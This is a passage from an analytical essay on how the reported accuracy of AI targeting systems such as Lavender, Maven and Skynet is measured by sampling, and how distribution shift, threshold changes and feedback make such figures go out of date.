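Even if the overall accuracy figure is correct, it may not match the accuracy of any group on the list. Suppose 80% of the nominations each rest on several kinds of evidence, and 97.5% of these nominations are right. The other 20% rest on phone data alone, and only 60% of them are right. Overall accuracy is still 90%, because 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. A list of 37,000 names would then include 3,700 wrong ones, and 2,960 of those would be among the 7,400 people nominated on phone data alone.

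A simple random sample of 300 would include about 60 people from that group. If reviewers found that 36 of them were correctly nominated, the Wilson interval for the group would run from 47.4% to 71.4%. That interval is wide, but it would show that accuracy in the group is much lower than average, provided someone counts the group separately.

In stratified sampling, analysts plan for this separate count by dividing the list into groups, called strata, and drawing a random sample from each. Dodge and Romig recommend sampling each stratum in proportion to its size when a batch seems to vary in quality. An army worried about a small group could oversample it instead. If it checked 150 names from each group and found the same rates, the interval for the phone-data group would narrow to between 52.0% and 67.5%. To estimate the precision of the whole list, it would then have to weight each group's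 result by that group's share of the list. Pooling the 300 verdicts without weighting would give about 79%.

With these results, a commander could demand more evidence for the phone-data group and concentrate the analysts there. But someone has to suspect in advance which groups might differ, and dividing the sample into many groups leaves few names in each. Dividing 300 names among ten districts and two ranks, for example, leaves an average of 15 per group. If 14 of 15 are right, the interval for that group's accuracy runs from 70% to 99%.

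### People outside the sample

An army cannot estimate recall by checking nominations, because the people the system missed are not on the list. In the earlier example, the system made 4,000 right nominations and 444 wrong ones. Its precision is 90% whether the armed group has 5,000 members or 40,000, but its recall is 80% in the first case and 10% in the second. An army therefore cannot conclude from 90% precision that it has found most of its enemy.

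To estimate recall, analysts must also sample the people the system passed over. *Beyond fabrication* uses this kind of design, drawing about 40% of its sampled claims from those an automated checker had certified and the rest from those it had not.

Recall is harder to estimate when the class sought is rare. If the group has 5,000 members, the system in the example missed 1,000 of them. A random sample of 300 from the 95,556 people it did not nominate would contain about three members. If the sample contained exactly three, the Wilson interval for the number missed would run from about 330 to 2,770. Even if analysts knew that exactly 4,000 nominations were right, they could place recall only between 59% and 92%.

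Nominations outside the sample stay on the list unexamined. Reviewers can remove the 30 wrong nominations they find in a sample of 300, but if the other 36,700 are wrong at the same rate, about 3,670 errors remain. A larger sample would settle individual cases only for the extra people examined.

### Acceptance sampling

The cartridge factory's spot check is an example of acceptance sampling, in which an inspector accepts a whole batch of goods if a random sample contains few enough defects. According to NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?*, the US military used this method to test bullets in the Second World War.

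Sampling inspection began in the Bell telephone system, which employed Harold Dodge and Harry Romig and used versions of their procedures from the 1920s. *A Method of Sampling Inspection* (Dodge and Romig, 1929) presented it as a way to protect buyers from defective goods with as little inspection as possible. According to *Introduction Historical Background*, a chapter in an online textbook on quality control, the US Army's Picatinny Arsenal was using sampling by 1934, and the two men completed a set of tables for Army Ordnance in 1942.

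One example in Dodge and Romig's 1941 paper is a batch of 1,000 pieces. The buyer wants no more than a 10% chance of accepting a batch in which 3% of the pieces are defective. The inspector tests 170 pieces and accepts the batch if no more than two are defective. Otherwise, the inspector examines the remaining 830 and corrects or replaces every defective piece. If the factory's usual defect rate is 0.45%, about 96% of batches pass, and the inspector examines an average of 205 pieces per batch.

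Acceptance sampling, an apparent precedent for approving targets from a sample, has much stricter standards than the reported Lavender check. Dodge and Romig's tables for judging single batches cover tolerances from 0.5% to 10%. Even at the most lenient tolerance, a batch that is 10% defective has about a one-in-ten chance of passing. By that standard, a target list with one wrong name in ten would usually fail, and staff would have to examine every name on it. Inspectors also take a new sample from each batch, whereas the army reportedly approved Lavender's later lists based on a single sample.

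The tables rest on several assumptions that are hard to meet in targeting:

- The pieces in a batch come from a common source and essentially the same conditions. A target list may combine people whom the system identified from very different data.
- The inspector never overlooks a defect. Reviewers of nominations clearly can.
- The buyer does not need to be sure about each piece. Dodge and Romig say that a buyer who samples gives up that assurance, and that vital characteristics may be unsuitable for sampling if full inspection is feasible. *Attribute Sampling Plans*, another textbook chapter, likewise says that only inspecting every item can provide it.

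NIST stresses that acceptance sampling is mainly for deciding what to do with a batch, not for estimating its quality. The army reportedly used one check for both purposes, to produce the 90% figure and to justify the general approval.

Lives can depend on bullets too, so the stakes of targeting alone don't invalidate the comparison between testing bullets and checking nominations. But inspectors have to test a sample of bullets because firing one destroys it. Analysts can examine a nomination without using it up, so only savings in time and labour can justify checking just some of them.

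### Deming's rule

W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who taught quality control to war industries in the 1940s, held that under certain conditions a company minimises its costs by inspecting either every incoming part or none. *Inspecting Supplier Material*, an article by the software vendor SPC for Excel, calls this the "all-or-none rule" and attributes it to his book *Out of the Crisis*.

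Let A be the cost of checking one item, B the cost of missing one defect, and e the share of items that are defective. Checking an item costs A, while using it unchecked costs e × B on average. The same comparison applies to every item, so it is cheaper to check the whole batch if e is greater than A ÷ B, and to check none of it if e is smaller. Checking half the batch would help only if the results helped predict defects in the other half. They don't when defects occur independently at a known, steady rate, just as ten coin tosses don't help predict the next ten.

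At an error rate of 10%, the rule is to check every nomination unless the time a check takes is worth more than a tenth of the harm done by an error. If each check takes two hours, analysts would spend an average of 20 hours on checks for every wrong nomination among them. Skipping the checks would make sense only if those 20 hours were worth more than the harm of attacking the wrong person and, in strikes like those Abraham's sources described, the people at home with him.

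If reviewers missed half of the wrong nominations, they would prevent only half of the harm, and the army would spend 40 hours for each error it caught. The time needed also varies between groups. With perfect reviewers, finding one wrong nomination would take five hours in the phone-data group, where 40% are wrong, and 80 hours in the better-documented group, where 2.5% are wrong.

Under Deming's rule, the officer who thought junior militants were not worth verifying implied that the loss from a check is more than a tenth of the loss from a mistake. Analysts' wages could hardly amount to that much, but delay also does military harm. While an analyst reads a file, the target may attack someone if he really is a militant, and the analyst is not working on a more dangerous target. If the harm from delay is great enough, the rule favours skipping the check.

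But the rule compares only two options, checking an item and using it unchecked. An army can also wait to act on a nomination until someone has time to examine it. Checking 37,000 nominations at two hours each would take 74,000 hours, and an army without that much time could attack fewer people instead of skipping the checks.

The rule's assumptions also suit factory inspection better than military targeting. According to SPC for Excel, the rule applies to a single part when the company tests the finished product before it leaves and a defective part will make the product fail that test. A missed defect therefore wastes some of the company's work. The reported Lavender process had no such final test, and a strike on the wrong man cannot be undone.

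A company also pays for both the inspection and the defects it misses. In targeting, the army pays for the check, but the people it attacks bear most of the harm from missed errors. If the army counted only its own losses, a wrong nomination might cost it little more than a wasted bomb, and under the rule it would check almost nobody.

Many people would object to weighing mistaken deaths against analysts' time at all, because a man nominated by mistake has a claim not to be killed, and saving analysts' time does not compensate him. A defender of the rule can reply that armies already make such trade-offs whenever they decide how many analysts to assign, and that stating the value placed on a life at least opens it to criticism. At a 10% error rate the two sides need not settle this, because anyone who values a life above 20 hours of office work would favour checking unless delay did great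 harm. If a system were wrong only once in 10,000 nominations, however, analysts would spend 20,000 hours for each error they found, and under the rule the army would stop checking if it valued a life at less than that. Someone who believes that every person is owed an examination before an attack would want the checks to continue however many hours they took.

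## Why measured accuracy changes when the targets change

A sample-based accuracy check measures accuracy for the list the sample came from. An army that gives a general approval then applies the result to future lists, which may differ from the first. The army may lower the threshold or broaden the definition of the class it seeks, as reportedly happened with Lavender. The people it screens may flee, hide, die or change phones. Statisticians use the term distribution shift when the data or population a system is used on differs from the one it was checked on. The figures in the worked examples below are illustrative and are not estimates of Lavender's performance.

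### A lower threshold

Suppose a system nominates 15,000 people and 90% of the nominations are correct. The army then lowers the threshold, which adds 22,000 people, and only half of the new nominations are correct. The full list of 37,000 contains 13,500 + 11,000 = 24,500 correct nominations, so precision has fallen from 90% to about 66%. The number of wrong nominations has risen from 1,500 to 12,500.

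The 66% is the average precision of the whole list, and the 50% is the marginal precision, which covers only the names the change added. A commander deciding whether to lower the threshold needs the marginal figure, because the first 15,000 names are on the list either way. Analysts can't estimate it from the original sample, because none of the 22,000 added names was on the list when they drew that sample. They would have to sample the new names separately. If they checked 300 and found 150 right, the 95% interval would run from 44% to 56%.

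Marginal precision matters even if the threshold never moves, because the names just above it are usually the least certain on the list. In *The edge of discovery*, Soloff, Xiang and Fithian (2022) studied the same problem in scientific testing, where researchers screen many hypotheses and follow up the promising ones. In some of their simulations, a standard method for limiting false discoveries kept their expected share at or below 5%, yet the last discovery it accepted was false more than 30% of the time.

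A list's average accuracy is a poor guide to where its threshold belongs. Suppose a commander thinks one wrong attack does enough harm to cancel the benefit of nine right ones. A list with 90% precision then has no net value. Cutting the names near the threshold, where more than one in ten is wrong, would improve it. The commander should therefore want every name to have at least a 90% chance of being right, which would usually put the average well above 90%. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) makes a similar point about common error measures, which mostly describe cases far from the threshold.

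Analysts can look for this pattern if they recorded the scores of the people in their sample. In a sample of 300, they could count the 30 lowest-scoring names separately. If 20 of the 30 were right, the interval would run from 49% to 81%. That is too wide to give a reliable figure, but the result would be a good reason not to lower the threshold further without another check.

### Fewer members in the population

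Precision can also fall while the software and the threshold stay the same. Suppose the system screens N people, and a share π of them belong to the class sought. If its recall is s, it rightly nominates sπN people. If its false-positive rate is f, it wrongly nominates f(1 − π)N others. Precision is the number of right nominations divided by the total, and N cancels out:

precision = sπ ÷ (sπ + f(1 − π))

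The system in the earlier example had a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of about 0.468%. The table shows what happens if both stay fixed while prevalence falls.

| Prevalence | Right nominations per 100,000 people | Wrong nominations per 100,000 people | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4,000 | 444 | 90% |
| 2% | 1,600 | 458 | 78% |
| 1% | 800 | 463 | 63% |

As prevalence falls, the number of correct nominations falls in proportion, but the number of wrong nominations hardly changes, because nearly everyone screened is outside the class in all three rows.

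A system's precision at low prevalence depends on its likelihood ratio, which is recall divided by the false-positive rate. Pollanen (2026) calculates the ratio needed for a given precision in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, a study of software that predicts which US defendants will commit violence before trial. A precision of 90% requires a ratio of 171 at 5% prevalence, 441 at 2% and 891 at 1%. The example system has a ratio of 171, so it only just reaches 90% precision at 5% prevalence. To reach 90% at 1% prevalence with the same recall, it would need a false-positive rate of about 0.09%. Pollanen puts the ratio of existing pretrial tools at roughly 2 to 6. Rescaling their scores would not help, because it leaves people ranked in the same order.

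Attacks can lower prevalence. If an army killed or captured everyone the example system nominated at 5% prevalence, the 1,000 members it had missed would make up about 1% of the people left. They would also be harder to find, since the system had already failed to identify them from their data. If the system's recall for them were only 40%, its precision would be about 46%.

Hiding has a similar effect on a system that scores phone users. Fighters who stop using phones drop out of the data, so fighters make up a smaller share of the people still in it.

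Precision can rise or fall when civilians flee. Human Rights Watch says Israel's military displaced about 1.9 million people in Gaza, or 90% of the population. Suppose two districts each have 100,000 residents, including 5,000 members of an armed group, and 80,000 civilians flee from the first district to the second. If recall and the false-positive rate stayed the same, precision would rise to about 98% in the first district and fall to about 83% in the second. There seems to be no public measurement of how prevalence changed in any part of Gaza.

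Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, were able to measure the effect in financial data, because official records showed which detections were real. Their detector looked for sudden price moves that would mark an economic announcement. They ran it on three sets of dates:

- On the US central bank's scheduled meeting dates, every date had an announcement and precision was 100%.
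- On the first Friday of each month, when the US government usually publishes job figures, 82% of the dates had an announcement and precision was 91%.
- On a run of business days around the monthly inflation figures, about 10% of the dates had an announcement and precision was 18.3%.

Someone who averaged the first two results would have expected 95.5% precision on the third set. The formula predicted 17.7%.

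The detector's false-positive rate was 36%. The first set of dates could not be used to measure this rate because every date in it had an announcement. An army could make the same mistake by checking its system only on men it already suspects. If half of those men are members and the system has 80% recall and 90% precision, its false-positive rate is 8.9%. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision would fall to about 32% in a general population where 5% are members.

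The formula gives a reliable correction only if recall and the false-positive rate stay fixed, and often they do not. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016), in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis*, explain that medical tests perform differently in different populations, partly because some populations contain more borderline cases. In their hypothetical example, researchers try a test for bacterial infection on infected patients from an ear, nose and throat clinic and on patients from an orthopaedic clinic, and find a recall of 97% and a false-positive rate of 3%. For a family doctor whose patients have a prevalence of 10%, the formula then predicts a precision of 78%. But in the general population the test has a recall of 72% and a false-positive rate of 8%, so its real precision is 50%. A targeting system could look better than it is for the same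 reason if analysts tested it only on known commanders and on people with no connection to an armed group, leaving out harder cases such as a man who once ran errands for the group.

### Changed data about the same people

A system's inputs can change even if nobody joins or leaves the armed group. For example, displaced civilians may change phones and addresses, which can raise their scores. In the example with 5% prevalence, if displacement pushes another 1% of civilians above the threshold, wrong nominations rise from 444 to 1,394 and precision falls from 90% to 74%.

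When families who have lost their phones share one, more calls are wrongly attributed to its registered owner. Human Rights Watch also points out that power cuts and damage to Gaza's phone network made location data less accurate.

Closer surveillance can have the same effect as displacement. Pollanen proves this for scores that count suspicious markers, such as past arrests. If police watch one group more closely, more of its innocent members collect enough markers to cross the threshold. This lowers the best achievable precision for that group, even if prevalence is the same in both groups. In one calculated example, it was one-sixth as high as in the other group. The proof assumes that genuine offenders have equally many markers in both groups. The gap would narrow if closer surveillance also found more markers on genuine offenders.

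How well a marker identifies enemies can also depend on who lives in an area. Bruun and Bo (2025), in *‘Constant care’ must be taken to address bias in military AI*, give the example of a system that treats prepaid phone cards as a sign of enemy status, although migrant workers use them too. Such a system might be less accurate in a town with many migrant workers than in one with few.

Image-recognition systems face similar problems. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a weapon whose developers train it on many landscapes but test it only in temperate parts of Europe. Repeated adjustments to improve the test results could make it perform worse in the tropics, possibly without anyone noticing until it was in use there.

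The same change in the data can have different causes. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Recorded listening may fall because customers are losing interest, or because a database fault has replaced their activity with zeros. More customers will leave in the first case, but in the second their behaviour has not changed. Likewise, a man's phone may go silent because he has gone into hiding, or because a strike has cut the power to the nearest mast.

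### A broader definition

Suppose an army uses a system to look for fighters in an armed group and finds that 90% of the people it nominates are fighters. The army then retrains the system to look for anyone who works for an organisation the group runs. The new system nominates 10,000 people, of whom 9,000 fit the broader definition but only 5,000 are fighters. Its precision is 90% by the new definition and 50% by the old one. A commander who hears that the system is "still 90% accurate" may not realise that half the people on the list are not fighters.

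Official definitions can be very broad. Human Rights Watch notes that Israel's military has banned Palestinian human rights organisations in the West Bank as "terrorist groups", and says training a targeting system on similar definitions could increase the risk to civilians.

If only the definition changes and the system still nominates the same people, analysts don't need a new sample. They can judge the 300 files they have already examined again by the new definition, which should take much less than two hours per file. Once developers retrain the system or change its threshold, it nominates different people, and the old files no longer represent the list.

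### Feedback from unchecked nominations

An army may also store the system's nominations and use them as data. If it approves all 4,444 nominations in the earlier example without checking them, its records will show 4,444 "confirmed" members, 444 of whom are not members.

Those records can distort the next accuracy check. If reviewers use the list of confirmed members as ground truth, they will mark all 444 as correct, and the system will appear to have 100% precision on any name it has nominated before.

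These errors can also make the system itself worse. Human Rights Watch believes that Lavender, or a tool based on the same technology, uses positive-unlabelled learning. This method trains software on a set of people who supposedly belong to a class and many others whose status is unknown. If the 444 false positives are added to the first set, the software will be trained to treat similar people as members of the class. Huang and colleagues explain that a detector's false positives do more harm than random errors because the detector selected them for their resemblance to true members of the class. Retraining on them would therefore tend to strengthen the patterns that caused the mistakes.

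The errors can also spread through contacts. If each of the 444 people regularly calls 30 civilians, up to 13,320 people gain a link to a "known member", and some of them may then cross the threshold. Pollanen cites work by Lum and Isaac on a similar loop in policing, where software trained on arrest records reproduced existing patterns of over-policing.

It is not publicly known whether Israel retrained Lavender on its own nominations. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* found no indication of a process to correct the model while it was in operational use. If there was no such process, the army would have avoided errors from retraining, but the software would have kept its original mistakes and could not have adjusted as people were displaced.

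Feedback does not have to make a system worse. If analysts examine each nomination properly before adding it to the training data, the wrong ones become useful examples of people the system should pass over. To do this, analysts must individually verify at least the nominations that the army wants to reuse.

### Estimating accuracy without new labels

In machine learning, a label is the correct answer for one case, such as whether a particular man is a member. After a shift, an army has plenty of new data but no new labels. It can see how many people now score above the threshold, and if it could calculate the new precision from that number, it would save a lot of work.

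Suppose the example system nominated 4,444 people out of 100,000 when analysts checked it, and a month later it nominates 8,000 out of 100,000. Each row of the table assumes a different cause for the increase.

| Assumption | Right nominations | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| People with the same data are as likely to be members as before, but more people now have suspicious data (covariate shift) | 7,200 | 90% |
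| Members and non-members each produce the same kinds of data as before, but there are more members (label shift) | 7,576 | 95% |
| There are no more members, but displacement has made more civilians look suspicious (concept shift) | 4,000 | 50% |

All three assumptions fit the count of 8,000. To find out which is true, someone has to establish whether some of the newly nominated people are members.

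Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) gave an early formal statement of this limit in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. They prove that even an analyst who knows everything about the old population, including the labels, and everything about the new one except the labels, cannot in general determine accuracy on the new one without an assumption. That assumption must settle how likely people with each kind of data now are to belong to each class. It follows that no single method works for every kind of shift. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) restates the need for assumptions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) adds that unlabelled data can reveal a change in the inputs, but not a change in how the inputs relate to the labels. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under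 Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) gives an extreme case, in which the inputs stay the same while random changes to the correct labels reduce accuracy.

Several methods produce an estimate anyway, and each relies on its own assumption:

- Reweighting takes the old labelled sample and gives more weight to the kinds of people who are now more common. It assumes covariate shift, and it also needs the old sample to include people of every kind now on the list.
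- Label-shift methods estimate the new prevalence from unlabelled data. Zhang (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, presents one that beat the leading alternative on standard sets of images. It assumes that the members of each class look the same as before, which is unlikely when fighters are hiding and civilians are fleeing.
- Confidence methods use the system's own certainty. Garg and colleagues choose a cut-off so that the share of old cases above it equals the known accuracy, and then take the share of new cases above it as the new accuracy. Their estimates were two to four times more accurate than those of earlier methods. The method assumes that the same cut-off still works on the new cases, so it fails if the system becomes confidently wrong.
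- Optimal transport matches new records to old ones and carries the old labels over. It assumes that only the recording of the data has changed, as in a database fault.

Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues (2025), in *Suitability Filter*, use confidence to test only whether accuracy has dropped by more than a set margin. On a land-use classification task, their test detected every drop of more than three percentage points. The test relies on estimates of how likely each answer is to be correct, which must remain reliable on the new population. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee this without assumptions about how the two populations differ.

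Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong. They simulated a fall in subscribers' activity, a database fault, and both together, and estimated the streaming model's F1 score each time. The table gives the average error of each estimate, so lower is better.

| Simulated change | Assuming no change | Reweighting | Optimal transport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less active subscribers | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
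| Database fault | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only when its assumption was true. When both changes happened together, the old score was a better estimate than either method produced. Leest and colleagues propose reproducing both kinds of change in old labelled data, which generally improved the estimates. But their approach needs records of what went wrong in the data pipeline. An army may have such records for its own databases, but it has none explaining why people in an enemy city changed phones.

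### Keeping the figure current

The most dependable remedy is to label a new sample after every change in the threshold, the definition, the software or the data sources, and after any large movement of people. At two hours per nomination, checking 300 takes 600 analyst-hours, or 30 hours for 20 analysts working around the clock. A weekly check of that size would take about 18% of their time. The army would also have to decide whether to pause attacks on unverified nominations during those 30 hours or keep using the old accuracy figure.

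A sample of 300 is enough to detect large changes but can miss smaller ones. If precision had fallen from 90% to 78% and the sample matched it, the interval would run from 73% to 82%, which excludes 90%. If precision had fallen only to 87%, the interval would run from 83% to 90.3%, which includes 90%, so the army could not be sure that precision had changed. That smaller drop would mean 1,110 more wrong nominations in a list of 37,000.

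Some answers may not be available in time, however much effort goes into finding them. Leest and colleagues note that a lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower defaults. An army may learn a man's true status only when it captures documents or talks to people who knew him, if it ever does.

Frequent checks also make false alarms more likely. An army that ran a test with a 5% false-alarm rate every week would have about a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, if the results were independent. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, offer a method that limits the chance of any false alarm, however long the monitoring lasts. In each round, people label a small random batch, and a model predicts the labels of a much larger one. The human labels are used to correct the model's bias.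 The monitor raises an alarm when there is strong statistical evidence that the average error rate has risen above the original rate by more than a set tolerance.

This could reduce the number of files that analysts have to read, but in targeting, a sudden failure may take time to show because the monitor tracks the average error since monitoring began. If 10% of nominations were wrong in each of the first nine weeks and 40% in the tenth, the average would be only 13%. With a tolerance of five percentage points, the monitor would not raise an alarm.

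Drift alarms take less work because they need no labels. Software can watch for changes in the inputs, such as a jump in the number of people who change phones or score above the threshold, and warn staff almost at once. But Leest and colleagues report that measures of these changes are only weakly related to losses in performance. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) notes that many detectors raise alarms over harmless shifts and proposes one designed to ignore them. An alarm can also miss a harmful change that leaves the inputs looking normal. Alarms are most useful for prompting analysts to draw a new sample, though in a war that displaces most of a population they might go off every day.

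An army can also limit where it uses the result. If the sample covered one region, one threshold and men with at least two kinds of evidence against them, the army can restrict its approval to nominations that meet the same conditions. Analysts would verify the rest individually or discard them. The limits don't delay nominations that meet them, but fewer targets can skip individual verification. Software can enforce a minimum score, but it can't detect whether people in the region still use their phones the same way. Bruun and Bo recommend a stricter limit for autonomous weapons whose target selections nobody can verify after activation. They would confine these weapons to situations where bias is unlikely to cause harm, such as attacks on clearly identifiable military objects in areas without civilians.

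Finally, the approval could lapse automatically after a fixed period, after a set number of nominations, or as soon as anyone changed the threshold or the definition, much as a factory inspector's approval covers only one batch. A limit on nominations would reduce the harm from a shift that nobody noticed. If precision fell from 90% to 63% just after a check, an approval that lapsed after 1,000 nominations would let through about 270 more wrong ones than expected, while without a limit the errors would keep accumulating. An automatic lapse is easy to program, but each renewal requires another sample, with at least the same 30-hour delay. If approval lapsed during heavy fighting, commanders would be under pressure to renew it without a new sample.

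### When an old figure is still usable

An old accuracy figure can still be right. For a system that finds large radar stations in satellite images, last month's precision is good evidence for this month's if the software, the threshold, the satellites, the season and the enemy's equipment are the same. These conditions are much less likely to hold for a system that classifies people by their phone use, because people change their habits in war and fighters have a strong reason to avoid whatever the system looks for.

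An old accuracy figure can also help with planning. A commander whose last check found 90% precision can use that figure to estimate how many analysts the next list will need, because an error in the estimate would only waste time.

Some changes make an old figure too low, so it can still serve as a cautious estimate. Raising the threshold, for example, usually increases precision if nothing else changes. Analysts who recorded the scores in their sample can calculate the new figure without checking anyone else. If 180 of the 300 people in the sample were above the new threshold and 171 of those nominations were correct, precision would be 95%, with an interval from 91% to 97%.

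If only prevalence has changed, an army can update the figure with the formula, but it needs to know recall, the false-positive rate and the new prevalence. To measure prevalence directly, analysts would have to check whether people picked at random from the whole population are members. At 2% prevalence, a random sample of 300 would contain only about six members. Checking 300 new nominations would take no more work and would measure precision directly.

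## Tests and field records of other targeting systems

Theory explains why accuracy can change when a military uses a system on new targets, but the size of the change has to be measured. The published measurements come from image-recognition software, a program that scored phone records, and strikes in Somalia. A strike in Iran also shows how a target record can go out of date. None of the sources on these cases describes a military checking a sample instead of examining each target, so they are evidence only about how accuracy figures and target records become outdated.

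### The Air Force test

In December 2021 Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a recent test of an experimental target-recognition program. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program did well at spotting a single surface-to-surface missile that a sensor viewed at an angle. The Air Force then gave it data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said that with this data the program was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

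The 90% figure was the program's own estimate of how likely its answers were to be right, and Simpson called it "confidently wrong". A user who trusted that estimate would have expected 10 errors in every 100 answers and got about 75. Simpson's published remarks include no measured accuracy for the first sensor, so the 90% and 25% figures don't show how much accuracy fell.

Methods that infer accuracy from a system's confidence could therefore have missed the problem. Someone had to compare the program's answers with what was in the images to find it.

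The sensor, the viewing angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so the result does not show which of them caused the failure. Simpson blamed the training data. Missy Cummings, a researcher and former Navy aviator, calls software "brittle" when it works only in a narrow set of conditions, often because its developers trained it on too many images from one vantage point. Photographing Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle is much harder than filming more pedestrians for driverless cars, so military developers increasingly add artificial images to their training data.

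Simpson did not think the Air Force should give up on such software. His account doesn't give the number of images or define a correct answer, so nobody can calculate a margin of error for the 25%. The program was also experimental and is now at least five years old, so the test is more useful for understanding how such software fails than for estimating how often today's software does.

### Maven's image recognition

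Project Maven, the Pentagon program behind the Maven Smart System, began in April 2017 with software that recognised objects in drone video. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* gives an accuracy figure from Maven's first combat trials. Later figures come from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who published a book about the program in 2026. Two reviews of the book, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026) and *Point, click, destroy*, repeat some of her figures. Military Times and the newsletter item *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* summarise test results that Bloomberg published in 2024.

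| Setting | Reported result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| One week into the first combat trials, from December 2017 | About 80% accurate on people, vehicles and types of building | Trajectory Magazine |
| Early use in Somalia | More than half of detections wrong | Kraus |
| Afghanistan | 70% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
| The Philippines, with models that had reached 70% in Afghanistan | 30% success | *Point, click, destroy* |
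| Tests published in 2024 | About 60% of objects identified correctly, against 84% for human analysts | *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting* |
| Bad weather or poor visibility, published in 2024 | Below 30% | Military Times |

The clearest evidence of distribution shift is the fall in accuracy from 70% in Afghanistan to 30% in the Philippines. The models had to detect people against dusty yellow ground in Afghanistan and against thick green jungle in the Philippines. If analysts had checked 300 detections in Afghanistan and found 210 correct, the 95% interval would have run from 65% to 75%, and the result in the Philippines would have been less than half its lower end. The interval accounts for random sampling error in Afghanistan but not for a change in terrain.

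New terrain does not explain every failure, because Maven's early models apparently performed poorly even in the country where their training footage was filmed. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. According to Kraus, the early detections that were wrong more than half the time were also made in Somalia.

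The figures in the table measure different things, so they do not form a single trend. The Somali figure is for precision, which was below 50%. The 60% in the 2024 tests appears to be the share of objects that Maven identified correctly. It does not measure how many farm trucks the software labelled as military vehicles, which a commander would need to know before attacking the vehicles on its list.

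The unit counted can change the result of an accuracy check. Manson told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that the early models judged each frame of video separately, so their detections flickered on and off. Suppose a model recognises a truck in 30% of frames. If the frames were independent, it would mark the truck at least once in ten frames 97% of the time. But a truck that blends into the jungle in one frame will probably do so in the next, so the real figure would be lower. Each frame is also another chance for a false detection. An accuracy rate per frame therefore cannot be used as a rate per truck.

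The comparison with human analysts has limits too. Out of 100 objects, Maven failed to identify about 40 correctly and the analysts about 16. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would fail on only about six, and a team of people and software could do better than either alone. But the same cloud or camouflage can cause both to fail, and the published results do not include a score for the team or for analysts in bad weather. Comparing Maven's "below 30%" in bad weather with the analysts' 84% would be misleading, because people also see less in fog.

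An overall rate also depends on the mix of conditions in the test. Suppose a fifth of the images showed bad weather and Maven got 30% of those right. To score 60% overall, it would have had to get 67.5% of the others right. In a winter campaign where half the images showed bad weather, the same software would score about 49%. A commander could avoid this surprise by asking for separate figures for clear and bad weather.

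In *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson recalls that when Russia invaded in February 2022, the models were not ready for Ukraine, for snow or for tanks. US staff gathered more satellite images and had contractors retrain the models overnight. The fighting also changed how targets looked, and the models struggled with Russian tanks whose turrets had been blown off. Training one algorithm could take 10,000 labelled images, according to *Point, click, destroy*.

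The work helped to some extent. By May 2022, Kraus writes, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was frequently passing Ukraine possible targets that it had found with Maven's help, and on its busiest day it passed 267. Retraining can therefore recover some of the accuracy a model loses in a new setting, if someone notices the loss and has images to retrain it with. Each retrained model's accuracy then has to be measured again.

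The 2024 figures are out of date. The Pentagon has since expanded Maven and connected it to large language models. There seems to be no newer public accuracy rate for its image recognition, including in the Iran war, so outsiders can't tell how much it has improved. In March 2026 Manson said that automatic target recognition aboard attack drones had not yet succeeded. She blamed late software, difficult integration and infighting as well as the technology. In demonstrations, Maven's models sometimes recognised Chinese destroyers, but she told Hendrix that sea spray on a camera lens could make the software lose track of a ship. US officials argued to her that more error would be tolerable at sea than in a city, because a miss at sea would hit water rather than civilians.

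Targeting capacity has grown faster than public evidence about accuracy. GZERO Media (2026) reports Manson's estimate that language models raised the number of targets the system could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. If the system ran at full capacity, its error rate would have to fall by four-fifths to keep the daily number of mistakes the same. Manson's book also quotes an officer who described agreeing with the software in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." This is close to approval without review, but the officer was still accepting recommendations one at a time, not approving a whole list because a sample had proved accurate.

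### Skynet's courier detector

Phone records are closer to Lavender's reported data than drone video is. The best public record of a test on phone records is NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), a set of leaked slides that analysts at the US National Security Agency wrote in June 2012. The analysts tested whether software could start with a few phones belonging to al-Qaeda couriers and find other phones used in similar ways. They had records for about 55 million phones and SIM cards seen in Pakistan, and measured 80 features of how each one travelled and communicated.

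The analysts had only seven known courier phones. They hid each one in turn, trained the software on the other six and on ordinary Pakistani phones, and checked how highly the software ranked the hidden phone. For comparison, they used 100,000 phones picked at random and assumed that none belonged to a courier.

Early experiments looked promising. The analysts then tested the same detector on the same couriers with a more realistic comparison group, limited to phones seen in Pakistan that had never left Pakistan or Afghanistan and did not belong to the United States or its closest allies. The detector did "much worse", probably because a Pakistani trader's phone is harder to tell apart from a courier's than a visiting foreigner's phone is.

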